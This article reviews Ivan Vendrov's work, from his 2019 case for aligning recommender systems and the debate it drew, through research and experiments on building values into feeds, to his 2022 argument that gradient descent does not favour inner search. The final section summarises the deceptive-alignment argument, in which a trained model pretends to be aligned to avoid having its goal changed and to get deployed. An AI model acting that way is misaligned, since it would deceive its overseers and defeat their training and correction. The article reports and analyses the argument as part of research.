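# Ivan Vendrov on Recommender Systems, AI and Human Values

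## The 2019 case for aligning recommender systems

Ivan Vendrov is a machine learning researcher and essayist who has worked at Google, at the AI company Anthropic and at Midjourney, which makes image-generation software. Throughout his public work, from research on recommender systems to recorded conversations about language models, he asks how to build technology that people would still approve of after thinking about it.

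As a master's student at the University of Toronto, Vendrov worked with Raquel Urtasun and Sanja Fidler on problems that combine computer vision and language. In *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015) treated a caption as an abstraction of the image it describes. They trained a model to place words, sentences and images in a single space where general things sit above specific ones. The model matched captions to images better than earlier methods, and it identified whether one concept is a kind of another with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for chaining together known pairs.

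Vendrov went from Toronto to Google. By November 2019, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues at Google Research in Mountain View, California, had written *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), about recommenders that ask their users questions. The *Ivan Vendrov* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists mostly recommender research from 2019 to 2023. He later published a memoir of events at Anthropic between October 2022 and May 2023.

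### Engagement and what users would endorse

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 May 2019, Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued that making recommender systems serve their users' values was among the best cause areas available, above all for people who could program or design products. Effective altruists try to work out where money and careers do the most good, and they call the problems they compare "cause areas".

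A recommender system is software that narrows many items to a few for a user to choose from. The essay's central examples are the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix, Twitter and Instagram. Search engines and shopping sites are less central, since users type in what they want.

The companies behind these products mostly tune them for engagement, meaning easily measured usage such as clicks, time spent and daily active users. Vendrov and Nixon argued that these numbers correlate only weakly with what users care about. Thousands of engineers were using advanced machine learning and a significant fraction of the world's computing power to raise these numbers, which made the weak correlation more likely to do damage.

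Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its users or humanity value rather than a poor substitute for it. For Vendrov and Nixon, a better-aligned recommender would take less effort for users to supervise and carry less risk of severe effects, such as showing someone traumatizing material. It would also optimize more for the user's "extrapolated volition", which is what the user would endorse on reflection, with more information and more time to deliberate, rather than what they want in the moment.

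One of their examples is a recommender that lets people describe long-term goals in ordinary language, such as getting fit, getting into college or spending more time with friends. It would then adjust its recommendations slightly, for example by showing more instructional videos or sending more insistent alerts about good social events nearby. Another example is a monthly summary of how a user's time was split among politics, sports, entertainment and educational content. The user would set an ideal split, and the recommender would steer toward it. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues returned to the monthly summary in *What are you optimizing for?* (2021).

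Both examples require the user to do something, which Vendrov and Nixon knew was a weakness. Facebook already let people rank particular friends' posts higher, but almost nobody did.

### The link to advanced AI

Vendrov and Nixon's strongest argument, in their view, was that work on recommenders would also help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They reasoned that the two share technical problems and that recommenders let researchers test solutions on real people. They expected researchers to learn faster from a deployed product than from toy environments, and early successes to attract money and talent.

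Robustness is one of the shared problems. An AI system should not fail catastrophically on inputs its designers never saw, including inputs chosen by an attacker. Intelligence agencies trying to sway elections and companies trying to climb search rankings constantly attack large recommenders, with resources no internal test team could match.

Several of the other problems concern what people can tell a machine about their values. The supply of good human feedback may limit how well anyone can align an AI system, and language carries more information per second than any other signal a person can give. Vendrov and Nixon added, more speculatively, that language might also represent human values unusually well, because people learn values partly through stories, myths and moral claims. Since feedback will remain scarce, researchers need methods that get more out of each label, such as letting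 the software choose the examples most worth asking about. A safe system should also be able to explain its choices and draw out what its users really prefer. Finally, the people who give feedback have biases and limits, and recommenders hold the largest datasets of real human decisions.

Vendrov's research at Google addressed a piece of this. Vendrov and colleagues started from a recommender that keeps a probability distribution, P, over what a user might like. For any question q that it could put to the user, the software works out how good its best recommendation would be after each possible answer, and weights those values by how likely each answer is. The result is the posterior expected utility, PEU. The expected value of information is what asking the question adds:

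EVOI(q; P) = PEU(q; P) − EU*(P)

Here EU*(P) is the expected utility of the best recommendation the software could make without asking a question. Finding the best question is hard because a catalog of a million items allows about 500 billion pairwise comparisons. Vendrov and colleagues treated the items in a question as points that could vary continuously in a space of attributes. They searched for a good question using the gradient methods that train neural networks, then replaced each hypothetical item with the nearest real one. The method matched the best existing techniques and scaled to large catalogs.

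This gives users a better way to state a preference. But they are still choosing between items at the moment of asking, and they may or may not endorse that choice a month later.

### Why companies had not already done it

If people would be better off with aligned recommenders, some company should have made money by building them. Vendrov and Nixon considered three possible structural reasons why none had. Aligned recommenders might have little commercial value. Aligning recommenders might be extremely difficult and expensive. Or a solution might be a public good, which benefits everyone, including competitors, so no single firm has enough reason to pay for it. They settled on a combination of the last two.

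They compared recommender alignment to AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular for classifying images. Google neither invented nor funded AlexNet, but it invested immense resources after the breakthrough. They thought recommender alignment would follow the same course. The open research was too risky for one company, and it was hard to fund because it spanned machine learning, product design and social science. They expected companies and venture capitalists to invest heavily once somebody showed that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable.

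In this model, aligned recommenders are inevitable, and altruists can only make them arrive sooner. At best, a single paper or prototype taking one to three person-years would bring the threshold of wide adoption five years closer. At worst, companies were already spending enough and any further effort would be wasted. The median guess was that a small research field of 10 to 30 people, working for 3 to 5 years, would bring the threshold 3 years closer.

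If companies will inevitably align recommender systems, it is harder to argue that others should get involved. Vendrov and Nixon themselves called this the most serious objection from an effective altruist's point of view, because altruists might do better to work on the parts of AI alignment that companies will neglect.

Several commenters on the essay thought companies lacked the incentive to align their recommender systems, since advertising rewards time on the site. One of them called this a coordination problem, not a research problem. Another commenter asked why Facebook didn't offer a switch to turn off inflammatory political news. Vendrov answered that perhaps 99% of users would never use it, so it wouldn't change the metrics that engineers and product managers are accountable for. He thought laziness was part of the reason, but that distrust mattered more, because people would worry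 about missing an important national story or a favorite comedian whom the filter had classed as inflammatory.

Vendrov maintained that research was the bigger bottleneck. He believed most companies would optimize for a robust and well-validated measure of alignment with user value, even if it somewhat reduced their short-term growth. As evidence he cited Twitter's call for research on the "health" of conversations and Facebook's decision to demote news. This evidence is weak because, although both companies were willing to look beyond clicks, neither had yet faced the choice he described between a trusted measure of user value and revenue.

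### The arithmetic

Vendrov and Nixon compared their cause with others using a framework from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization within effective altruism. The framework scores problems on their scale and on how neglected and solvable they are.

They measured scale in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, each equal to one year of life in full health. Facebook's users spent about 1 billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than a billion in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million. Vendrov and Nixon worked with a round 2.4 billion. Dividing by the 24 hours in a day gives 100 million people's worth of continuous time, or 100 million user-years every year. They then supposed that an hour with today's recommenders is 1% worse, in experienced wellbeing, than an hour with aligned ones:

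100 million user-years × 1% = 1 million QALYs lost per year

The estimate of hours is well founded, but the 1% is a guess that they called conservative, and the cost estimate depends on it. They allowed that the true cost might be a hundred times smaller or larger. The upper figure would be 100 million QALYs, equal to all the time people spend on these services, so it makes sense only if it includes damage to the rest of users' lives.

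The essay doesn't combine this figure with the median guess about adoption, but doing so gives 3 million QALYs (three years at 1 million a year) for 30 to 150 person-years of research, or 20,000 to 100,000 QALYs per person-year. The size of this estimate explains why the argument attracted effective altruists, but the estimate depends heavily on the 1% figure.

For the indirect benefit of reducing AI risk, Vendrov and Nixon used 80,000 Hours' estimate that the problem was worth 3 billion QALYs a year. The scores were as follows.

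| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned recommenders (direct) | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| Risks from AI (indirect) | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |

The scale is logarithmic, so adding scores multiplies the underlying quantities. The scores for the direct effect add up to between 20 (8 + 6 + 6) and 23 (8 + 8 + 7), and those for AI risk add up to between 23 (15 + 6 + 2) and 26 (15 + 8 + 3). On the same scale, 80,000 Hours gave climate change 20 and risks from AI 27.

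Neglectedness is the same in both rows. Thousands of people worked on recommenders, but Vendrov and Nixon guessed that fewer than 100 were working full-time on alignment rather than engagement. They thought that about 100 more people might solve most of the direct problem within a few years.

The solvability score for AI risk is the weakest number in the table. 80,000 Hours had estimated that doubling the effort on AI safety, then about $10 million a year, would reduce the risk by about 1%. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10% of the AGI alignment problem, though they could also imagine the share being 0.1% or 90%. Their estimate of the reduction in risk, 0.01 to 0.1%, is the product of the 1 to 10% range and the 80,000 Hours figure, but they didn't explain why the two should be multiplied. Solving a tenth of the alignment problem seems like it should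 reduce the risk by far more than 0.1%.

Vendrov attached a personal note saying he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". The two authors thought their model of the world was virtually certain to be wrong, and gave about a 30% chance that it was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

### How success could do harm

Vendrov and Nixon also asked whether aligned recommenders could make the larger AI problem worse. They worried most about false confidence. In 2019 the public was wary of letting AI systems decide on criminal sentences or medical treatment. If the AI that people used every day seemed empathetic and transparent, they would become less wary and hand more decisions to machines. If the techniques behind those recommenders then failed on more capable systems, the technical progress would have increased the danger.

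A further risk is dual use. A company could use software that reduces anger to increase it instead, and could use its understanding of a user's long-term goals to become deeply involved in that user's life. The same control would let a company hide criticism of itself.

Partial alignment is also risky, because a somewhat better system can fail in ways that are harder to notice. Some ideas cannot be conveyed without upsetting people. A recommender that suppressed anger might suppress justified anger at a genocide, or at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina, along with any political position that regularly upset people. This risk applies to one of the essay's own proposals, a filter for text that predictably makes people angry.

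### Rohin Shah's objections

The forum awarded the essay a prize. The most thorough criticism came from Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, in the comments. Vendrov and Nixon had opened the essay by blaming recommenders for addiction, harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. Shah followed the four links offered as evidence. Two were news articles, which he disregarded. Another was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and the last was a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, whose findings might be due to email as easily as to recommenders. Shah was not convinced either way about whether recommenders caused a major problem.

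Vendrov conceded the point, writing that he had come to the same view over the previous year and should have labeled his uncertainty better. A correction near the top of the essay, dated 18 October 2021, calls the evidence for concrete harms "quite weak and speculative" and adds that the main argument does not strongly depend on it.

That defense is largely sound. The 1% figure compares today's recommenders with better ones, so it could hold even if today's do no harm. But the concession leaves the figure without support from any study and removes much of the urgency.

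Shah's deeper objection was that without a specific problem to fix, nobody can tell whether a change to such a large system will help or hurt. Vendrov replied that some changes looked hugely positive in most circumstances, whether or not recommenders were doing damage. He proposed optimizing for users' considered judgments in retrospect, building natural-language interfaces, and opening the internals of recommenders to researchers. Shah responded with five ways these changes could go wrong.

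- A company collects as many considered judgments as it can afford and trains a model to predict them. The data prove too few, and the model gives high scores to something terrible that it never saw in training, such as posts encouraging suicide.
- The people who gave the judgments are unlike the other users. The recommender steers everyone away from "mindless fun", including those who wanted it.
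- People turn out to be bad at considered judgment. They strip out every pleasure that seems unvirtuous, the product becomes dull, and users leave.
- Given a natural-language interface, people ask for evidence that their opponents are terrible, and polarization rises sharply.
- Researchers open up a recommender and find gender and other biases, as they would in any algorithm by some measure. Bad publicity forces the company to drop it, and everyone is worse off.

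These are stories, as Shah said, and not evidence that the changes would fail. More data, or more representative data, would reduce the problem with the predictive model. The dull, virtuous feed is a more serious challenge to the essay, because the company in that story has built exactly what users said, on reflection, that they wanted. If reflection makes people too hard on themselves, recommenders should not aim for what people endorse on reflection. Another commenter suggested convening small groups of citizens to deliberate on recommender policy. Shah thought this might help but saw no strong reason to expect it to.

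Shah also asked why altruists should expect to do better than the companies' own staff, unless someone could point to a place where profit and the public good diverge. Shah advised readers who were mainly concerned about AGI to work directly on whatever seemed best for AGI alignment, which was unlikely to be recommenders. The two kinds of work call for similar skills, so few people would have a personal reason to choose recommenders instead. This is an objection to the higher-scoring row of the table.

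Vendrov found what he called "the real crux" in an earlier comment by Shah, who had written that AI alignment is about systems that act deliberately and make plans in situations their designers had not foreseen, and that recommenders do not do this. Vendrov disagreed. He said that a small but growing fraction of recommenders used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good outcomes, and that these could carry out complex new sequences of actions toward an objective in a changing world. Shah asked how he knew. He said most reinforcement learning systems seemed to repeat what had worked before, with possible exceptions among the largest, such as the game-playing programs AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. Vendrov did not answer in the thread.

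If Shah was right, work on recommenders would still produce much of the promised spillover, because resisting attackers and learning from scarce feedback are problems whether or not a system plans. But recommenders would give researchers little practice with the failure that worries them most, in which a capable planner pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

### An engineer's question

Ted Sanders, who worked on Netflix's recommender and later joined OpenAI, did not know what it meant to ask why recommenders were not already aligned. He argued that people would surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense. Beyond that, he knew of no way to measure alignment, so he could not tell whether anyone was making progress. Another commenter was less sure that recommenders met even this basic standard, having tried to turn off YouTube's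 recommendations because they took up too much time. The commenter proposed asking, as a minimal test, whether the user is better off because the recommender exists.

Vendrov and Sanders both thought companies lacked a validated metric. Vendrov told commenters who blamed incentives that companies were waiting for one, and Sanders described the same gap from inside one of those companies. They differed over whether research could fill it. Sanders pointed out that people say they prefer uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. Few of them rate what they watch, and fewer still will put effort into improving an app that takes up a tiny part of their day. Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so in theory it already has a reason to give people what they think is worth paying for. Sanders imagined Netflix serving people what they say they want and more of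 them unsubscribing. This could mean that they truly preferred to be without Netflix, or that they had never truly preferred what they said they wanted, and the cancellations alone would not show which.

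## Research on putting human values into recommender systems, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Vendrov, Nixon, Jonathan Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined what companies were doing in the absence of a trusted measure of user value. They collected cases in which engineers had changed a large recommender to serve a value such as diversity, wellbeing or accuracy, and asked what AI alignment research could add. Stray and Adler worked at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, and Hadfield-Menell was an alignment researcher at UC Berkeley. The paper gives no affiliation for Vendrov and Nixon. According to a footnote, their employer had their names withheld from earlier versions.

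### Three changes to real rankings

Clickbait is one of the oldest cases. Early recommenders ranked items by how likely people were to click, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles over good content. Yahoo and Facebook added dwell time, the time a person stays on a page before returning to the list. Facebook also compared how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it. These simple measures could not capture clickbait well, so Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained programs called classifiers to recognize it from examples people had labeled, and used them to track and reduce it. According to Stray and colleagues, the classifiers worked better than the simple measures because they drew on more human feedback and a more flexible model, though they give no figures.

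A Dutch news publisher wanted people to read fresher articles and wanted its recommender to draw on more of what it published. It modified the recommender to raise both freshness and coverage, the share of articles recommended to at least one reader. Here too, the paper describes the modification but does not report how much freshness or coverage changed.

The main wellbeing example is Facebook, which changed several of its recommenders in 2017 and 2018 to take account of "meaningful social interactions", which it used as a proxy for wellbeing. The effect could have been large, given the number of users, but by 2021 Facebook had published nothing about the outcome. The only wellbeing gain in the paper comes from a mobile health app, where researchers at the telecoms company Telefónica matched suggested activities to users' personalities, for example by recommending social events to extroverts.

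These cases show that companies will adjust a ranking for reasons other than clicks, but they are much weaker evidence that users were better off afterward.

### Values engineering

Most of the cases followed the same routine, which Stray and colleagues called values engineering:

1. Designers notice a bad outcome or a missed opportunity and name a concept for it, such as clickbait or healthy conversation.
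2. Paid workers label examples of the concept. Users supply more labels when they report spam or answer surveys.
3. Engineers train a classifier on the labels, so that software can score items nobody has reviewed.
4. Engineers use the scores to adjust the ranking. They can add the concept to the recommender's training objectives, favor product changes that move it in the right direction, or promote and demote individual items.

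The routine has worked for various problems, but companies apply it to one problem at a time, often after the problem is widespread. A fix can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. Optimizing for time spent in the app instead of clicks, for instance, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Each round of research, labeling and training takes months or years, which is too slow to serve billions of people in millions of communities.

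Users rarely help choose or define the concept. Because the process starts when a designer notices a problem, it favors the designers' moral views and problems that affect them and the people they know. The labels can introduce further bias. The New York Times used a "toxicity" classifier from Jigsaw, a group within Google, to sort comments before human review, and classifiers of this kind can misread comments in ways biased by race and gender.

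### Four proposals

Stray and colleagues wanted better measures of alignment and methods that could learn complex values directly from the people affected. They did not expect a single definition of value to suit every recommender, since people disagree about politics and value depends on context. But many values are widely shared, and governments already assess wellbeing by combining statistics with people's own reports of how they feel and what they do. Standard tests for each type of recommender would let researchers compare methods, which Sanders said he could not do.

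They also proposed participatory design, in which users and others affected by a recommender help to build it. Their example is a service that matches donated food with volunteer drivers and the organizations that need it. Researchers questioned drivers, donors, recipients and nonprofit staff, and built a model of each person's preferences. They used these models to cast votes on how to trade efficiency against equity, and counted the votes with a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher it is ranked. The researchers reported that the new system distributed food better and that participants saw it as fairer. A global video platform would find this harder, because it would first have to decide who the participants are and how to settle their competing demands.

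Interactive value learning would replace a fixed set of labels with a continuing exchange between user and recommender. Search engines cause fewer problems than endless feeds and autoplay, partly because people tell a search engine what they want. The paper suggests techniques such as inverse reward design, which treats the objective an engineer wrote down as evidence of what the engineer meant rather than a complete statement of it.

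The proposal closest to the 2019 essay was to design recommenders around deliberative judgments, the verdicts people give once they are informed and have had time to think. These can differ from what people do; many people, for example, report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect. A platform would show users a summary of their past month and, after they had reflected on it, ask them to rate how happy they were with it or how well it matched their goals. Giving a rating is easier for users than choosing an ideal split of their time, which the 2019 version required, and a company can use the ratings as training data.

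An example with invented numbers shows the effect of changing a recommender's target. A recommender ranks three videos for one person. For each video, it predicts the chance that the person will click on it and the rating out of 10 they would give it when looking back at the end of the month.

| Video | Chance of a click | Predicted later rating | Chance × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity feud | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
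| A friend's holiday | 20% | 7 | 1.4 |
| Exercises for a sore knee | 10% | 8 | 0.8 |

Ranking by clicks puts the feud first and the exercises last, while ranking by predicted rating reverses the order. A platform might prefer to multiply the two numbers, since a good video doesn't benefit someone who never opens it. This puts the friend's holiday first.

The ranking depends on how accurate the predicted ratings are. If the model mistakenly gave the feud a 5, the feud would score 1.5 (0.30 × 5) and return to the top. With this formula, rating errors matter most for the items people are most likely to click. This is a mild version of Shah's story about a company that trains its model on too few considered judgments.

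### The interdisciplinary synthesis

A year later, a much larger group addressed the same problem in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022). The paper synthesizes the knowledge of 21 authors from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. Stray and Hadfield-Menell worked on both this paper and the 2021 one. Vendrov is not among the 2022 paper's authors or thanked in its acknowledgments, and it cites neither the 2021 paper nor the 2019 essay. Other researchers have cited the 2021 paper, for example in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026).

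The synthesis lists 31 values, from usefulness and privacy to inspiration, tradition and environmental sustainability. Stray and colleagues merged earlier lists, including one from a large BBC study of its users, and refined the result with about 40 people from the Partnership on AI's member organizations. Almost every value comes with a possible measure and design change. For example, a company could measure inspiration with a psychological questionnaire and promote posts that a classifier identifies as inspiring. Such a list makes a company less dependent on what its designers happen to notice, although the people who refined it were professionals rather than ordinary users.

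They wrote about values as well as harms because a recommender always has to choose what to show, and a rule against false news, for example, does not determine which true news to include.

#### Measuring a value

Companies can measure a value through users' behavior, surveys or labels from human raters. Behavioral data is by far the most plentiful, but it can mislead. If older people read more slowly, a company that treats reading time as a measure of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are. Companies can also ask users directly in surveys. Facebook, for example, has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time. But only a small fraction of users ever answer a survey.

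Companies therefore train models to predict how each user would answer. Stray and colleagues found that this was common in industry, though there was almost no public research on it. The method resembles the 2021 proposal, but a quick survey involves less reflection than a monthly review. It also partly addresses Sanders's complaint that few people rate anything, because answers from a sample of users are enough to train the model. The predictions are still proxies, so a company has to keep checking them against real answers. Frequent checks might catch the failure in Shah's story before it did much damage.

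Checking does not help if the survey answers are poor. People tend to give answers that others would approve of, so some may praise uplifting documentaries without wanting to watch more of them. A model trained on their answers would learn that bias too, so Shah's worry about a dull, virtuous feed would remain.

#### Trading one value against another

The synthesis by Stray and colleagues includes some hard cases in which values conflict. In one hypothetical case, a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research shows that diet videos harm people with that condition. Stray and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, for the platform to withhold diet videos the user has asked for.

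They suggest social choice theory as a way to think about such conflicts. Each person *i* has a utility function, *u*, that scores the possible outcomes, and a welfare function combines the scores. In the simplest version, a company would choose the recommendation policy π with the highest expected total:

W(π) = E[u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ]

The formula leaves people with the difficult work of finding out what each person prefers, and deciding whose preferences count and which rights other people's preferences cannot override. The synthesis describes how Milli and colleagues estimated what viewing, liking or sharing a tweet indicates about its value to the user, by working out how these common actions related to a rarely used "see less often" control. The calculation was sophisticated, but it depended on their decision to treat that control as the true sign of displeasure.

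Staff inside a company settle much of the trade-off by negotiation. In an illustration based on the authors' experience, a news platform decides to show people more politically diverse articles. The team looks for unintended consequences, such as readers rejecting the other side's views more strongly, then develops a measure of diversity and tests the change on a small group. If engagement falls, staff must agree whether the gain in diversity is worth it. After launch, they limit how far later changes may reduce diversity, and they survey people to check that the measure still matches the concept. These later stages are a useful addition to values engineering as the 2021 paper describes it, which ends when engineers adjust the ranking.

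Most recommenders in use were "myopic", meaning that they predicted a user's immediate response and did not plan ahead. This supports Shah's 2019 view of the typical system, although reinforcement learning was becoming more practical, as Vendrov had said. The synthesis also reports that most recommender controls are used by no more than a few percent of users. In one experiment, people were more satisfied when they had controls, even though the controls had random effects. Designers of interactive value learning therefore cannot use satisfaction to judge whether users are really in control.

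### Experiments on alternative feeds

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults curated according to their stated preferences with a feed that maximized engagement. It measured similarity using rank-biased overlap, which compares two ordered lists and gives most weight to the top items. The participants' feeds were significantly less similar to the engagement feed than randomly generated feeds were.

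A random order is, on average, equally similar to any fixed order of the same posts, so this result means that shuffling the posts would have come closer to these users' stated wishes than engagement ranking did. The study suggests it is not safe to assume that people would prefer a recommender's choices of news to random ones, at least if stated preferences are the standard. Sanders had taken that preference as certain, and it may hold for films on Netflix.

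The participants' feeds also exposed them to opposing political views about as much as the engagement feed did, which counts against the fear that people who choose their own feeds will build echo chambers. This may be partly because 30% of the interviewees were political independents. Comparing lists cannot show whether people would keep using a service that gave them what they said they wanted, which was Sanders's other question.

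Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed people's real feeds on X, formerly Twitter. They recruited American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the election season, and 1,256 people completed the study. Each participant installed a browser extension that could reorder the feed as it loaded. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. It flagged any post that expressed at least four of them.

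One experiment, with 727 people, moved flagged posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen treatment group. A parallel experiment, with 529 people, added flagged posts. Both began with three days of unchanged feeds, followed by a week in which only the treatment groups' feeds were changed. Exposure to flagged posts fell by 91% in the first treatment group and rose by 23% in the second. The effects below are relative to the control groups, on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

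| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, while using the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

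Piccardi and colleagues say the lasting changes in warmth were about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American partisans. But the intervals are wide, and the true effects could be close to zero. Neither treatment changed how calm or excited people felt, and the effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

The experiment also found no statistically significant effect on engagement, including visits, time spent, posts, reshares and favorites. This is encouraging for Vendrov's view that companies would accept a better objective at a small cost, but it does not show that the cost is zero. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, which would be a drop of more than a third if the effect is real. Piccardi and colleagues expect any true effect on engagement to be small, but a company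 that depends on advertising would want a larger trial before ruling out a drop of that size.

The results partly answer Shah's doubt about whether recommenders cause a problem. They show that how a feed ranks hostile posts can change how people feel about their opponents within a week, but not that engagement ranking in general is to blame. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election found no evidence that a chronological feed affected polarization. The success of a narrower change fits Shah's advice to start from a specific problem, since the researchers chose one in advance and the effects went in the direction they predicted.

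The changes in anger and sadness are also the closest thing to a test of Vendrov and Nixon's guess that an hour with today's recommenders is 1% worse than it could be. They suggest that ranking alone can change the experience of using a feed, but converting a five-point change in anger into a fraction of a QALY would require another guess.

The experiment leaves open whether people would endorse the gentler feed. The researchers chose the value, and 74% of participants reported no noticeable effect on their experience of X, and people cannot approve or reject a change they do not know about. In this sense, the experiment was values engineering by outsiders, who used a language model to do the classifying.

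Language models make it easier to give users the choice. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Kolluri and colleagues used language-model classifiers to let people reorder their feeds in real time by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Handling many values at once largely answers the 2021 complaint that platforms deal with one problem at a time. But the system still relies on people using the controls, which most have so far declined to do.

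## Alignment arguments in 2022 and the months at Anthropic

Vendrov's work on recommenders was about objectives that engineers choose, but in August 2022 he took up the worry that training might give an AI system an objective nobody chose. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety discussion, he argued that a common reason for this worry was weak.

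### Search inside a trained network

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. A network's behavior depends on a large set of numbers called parameters, θ. The training software measures how badly the network does on some examples, which gives a loss, L, and works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

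θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, or slope, of the loss, and η sets the step size. The software repeats this step many times. Nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows, so researchers have to work out what kind of procedure training tends to produce.

One possibility is inner search, in which the network evaluates options and picks the one that best meets a goal. Vendrov counted a process as more "search-like" the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one. The route-finding algorithm A* is clearly search, while a thermostat clearly isn't, because it compares the temperature with a target and acts without evaluating alternatives.

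Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that inner search matters because a model that searches must select among options by some criterion, which becomes an objective of sorts. That objective may differ from the one its developers had in mind. Researchers worry most about a model that hides the difference. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* argues that a model that had a long-term goal and understood its own training would probably pretend to be aligned, because gradient descent would then change its goal less and people would be more likely to deploy it.

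Hubinger and his coauthors had argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training favors simple procedures and that search is a simple way to produce complicated behavior. A chess program that searches needs only the rules, a way to score positions and an instruction to look for the best move, whereas a table listing a good move for every position would be enormous.

### The cost of searching

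Vendrov objected that this argument uses the wrong kind of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity, the usual measure, is the length of the shortest program that does the job, however long that program takes to run. By this standard, one of the simplest ways to sort a list is bogosort, which shuffles the list until it is in order. Human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's.

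Gradient descent works under nearly the opposite constraints. Modern networks have a huge number of parameters to store habits in, but each run of the network has a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov gave the example of a network limited to 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training looks for the parameters that give the best approximate answer within these limits. A network that uses computation to compare candidates has less left for a better direct policy.

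Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has 1,000 units of computation for a decision and that roughly evaluating one option takes 100. It can compare ten options roughly, or use all 1,000 units to recognize a good option directly. Comparing options may be shorter to describe, but gradient descent will favor whichever procedure gives the lower loss. In a task full of regularities, that may well be direct recognition.

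Vendrov limited the claim in several ways. A network might still pursue goals the way a thermostat does, or through layers of such controllers. Search might also do better on tasks with few patterns to exploit, such as solving random mazes. Evolution, the usual example of a training process that produced goal-seeking minds, has to encode its designs in a small genome, which does favor short descriptions. Future training methods might have a similar bottleneck.

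He also suggested, more speculatively, that an agent trained from end to end might be safer than an AI tool that writes code in the style of human programmers, if the main danger is search for a simple, brittle objective. Some very short programs are extremely hard to predict, even though researchers tend to trust small programs they can read over large networks they cannot. The conclusion depends on both the argument about computation and the assumption that search generalizes worse than control at the same level of ability, which Vendrov offered as an intuition.

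### What counts as search

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Vendrov had defined search too narrowly. Wentworth used the term for a process that can take any problem in a broad class and return a plan that solves it. He argued that people search mostly by thinking about subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and evaluate few complete solutions. Such general methods greatly reduce the computation needed, which weakens the claim that search requires too much computation for a network. Vendrov answered that this kind of human reasoning was "not very search-like", and added a note to the post explaining his narrower meaning.

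Another commenter accepted the narrow definition but doubted that it mattered for alignment, because a network could avoid listing options and still be a general problem solver with a bad goal. They argued that people could not have built steam engines with a set of habits unless they had acquired those habits through long trial and error. Vendrov credited culture instead, since language and imitation let people accumulate knowledge over generations. His example of a capable system that probably does not weigh many possibilities before acting was AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft at a superhuman level. In 2019 Shah had listed AlphaStar among the few systems that might really plan.

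Vendrov conceded that the disagreement was "probably definitions", so his post supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. It gives a good reason to doubt that networks enumerate and score many options internally, but little reassurance about systems that reach the same plans more efficiently.

A separate objection was that simple behaviors occupy more of the space of possible parameters, so training should find them more often. Vendrov thought this argument needed extra assumptions. If a model is just a square matrix of numbers, a random one is almost certain to be invertible, and in general there is no description of what it does that is shorter than the matrix itself. Simpler matrices are so rare that the pressure toward them is negligible.

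Readers also asked how the post fitted with Hubinger's earlier argument about minimal circuits, the smallest computations that can perform a task. Hubinger had argued that if search is the most efficient way to do some task, then one can construct a task whose minimal circuit is deceptive. Vendrov disputed that search is the most efficient way, at least for modern tasks and architectures. Both could be right, because Hubinger was asking whether a penalty on computation could rule out deception completely, and Vendrov was asking what usually happens.

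Vendrov later applied the same reasoning to evolution. He agreed that an ideal planner would win with infinite computation, but asked why evolution should produce one when computation is scarce. Bacteria and people have done well without being perfectly consistent, meaning that they can accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. He left open whether that would change as intelligence increased.

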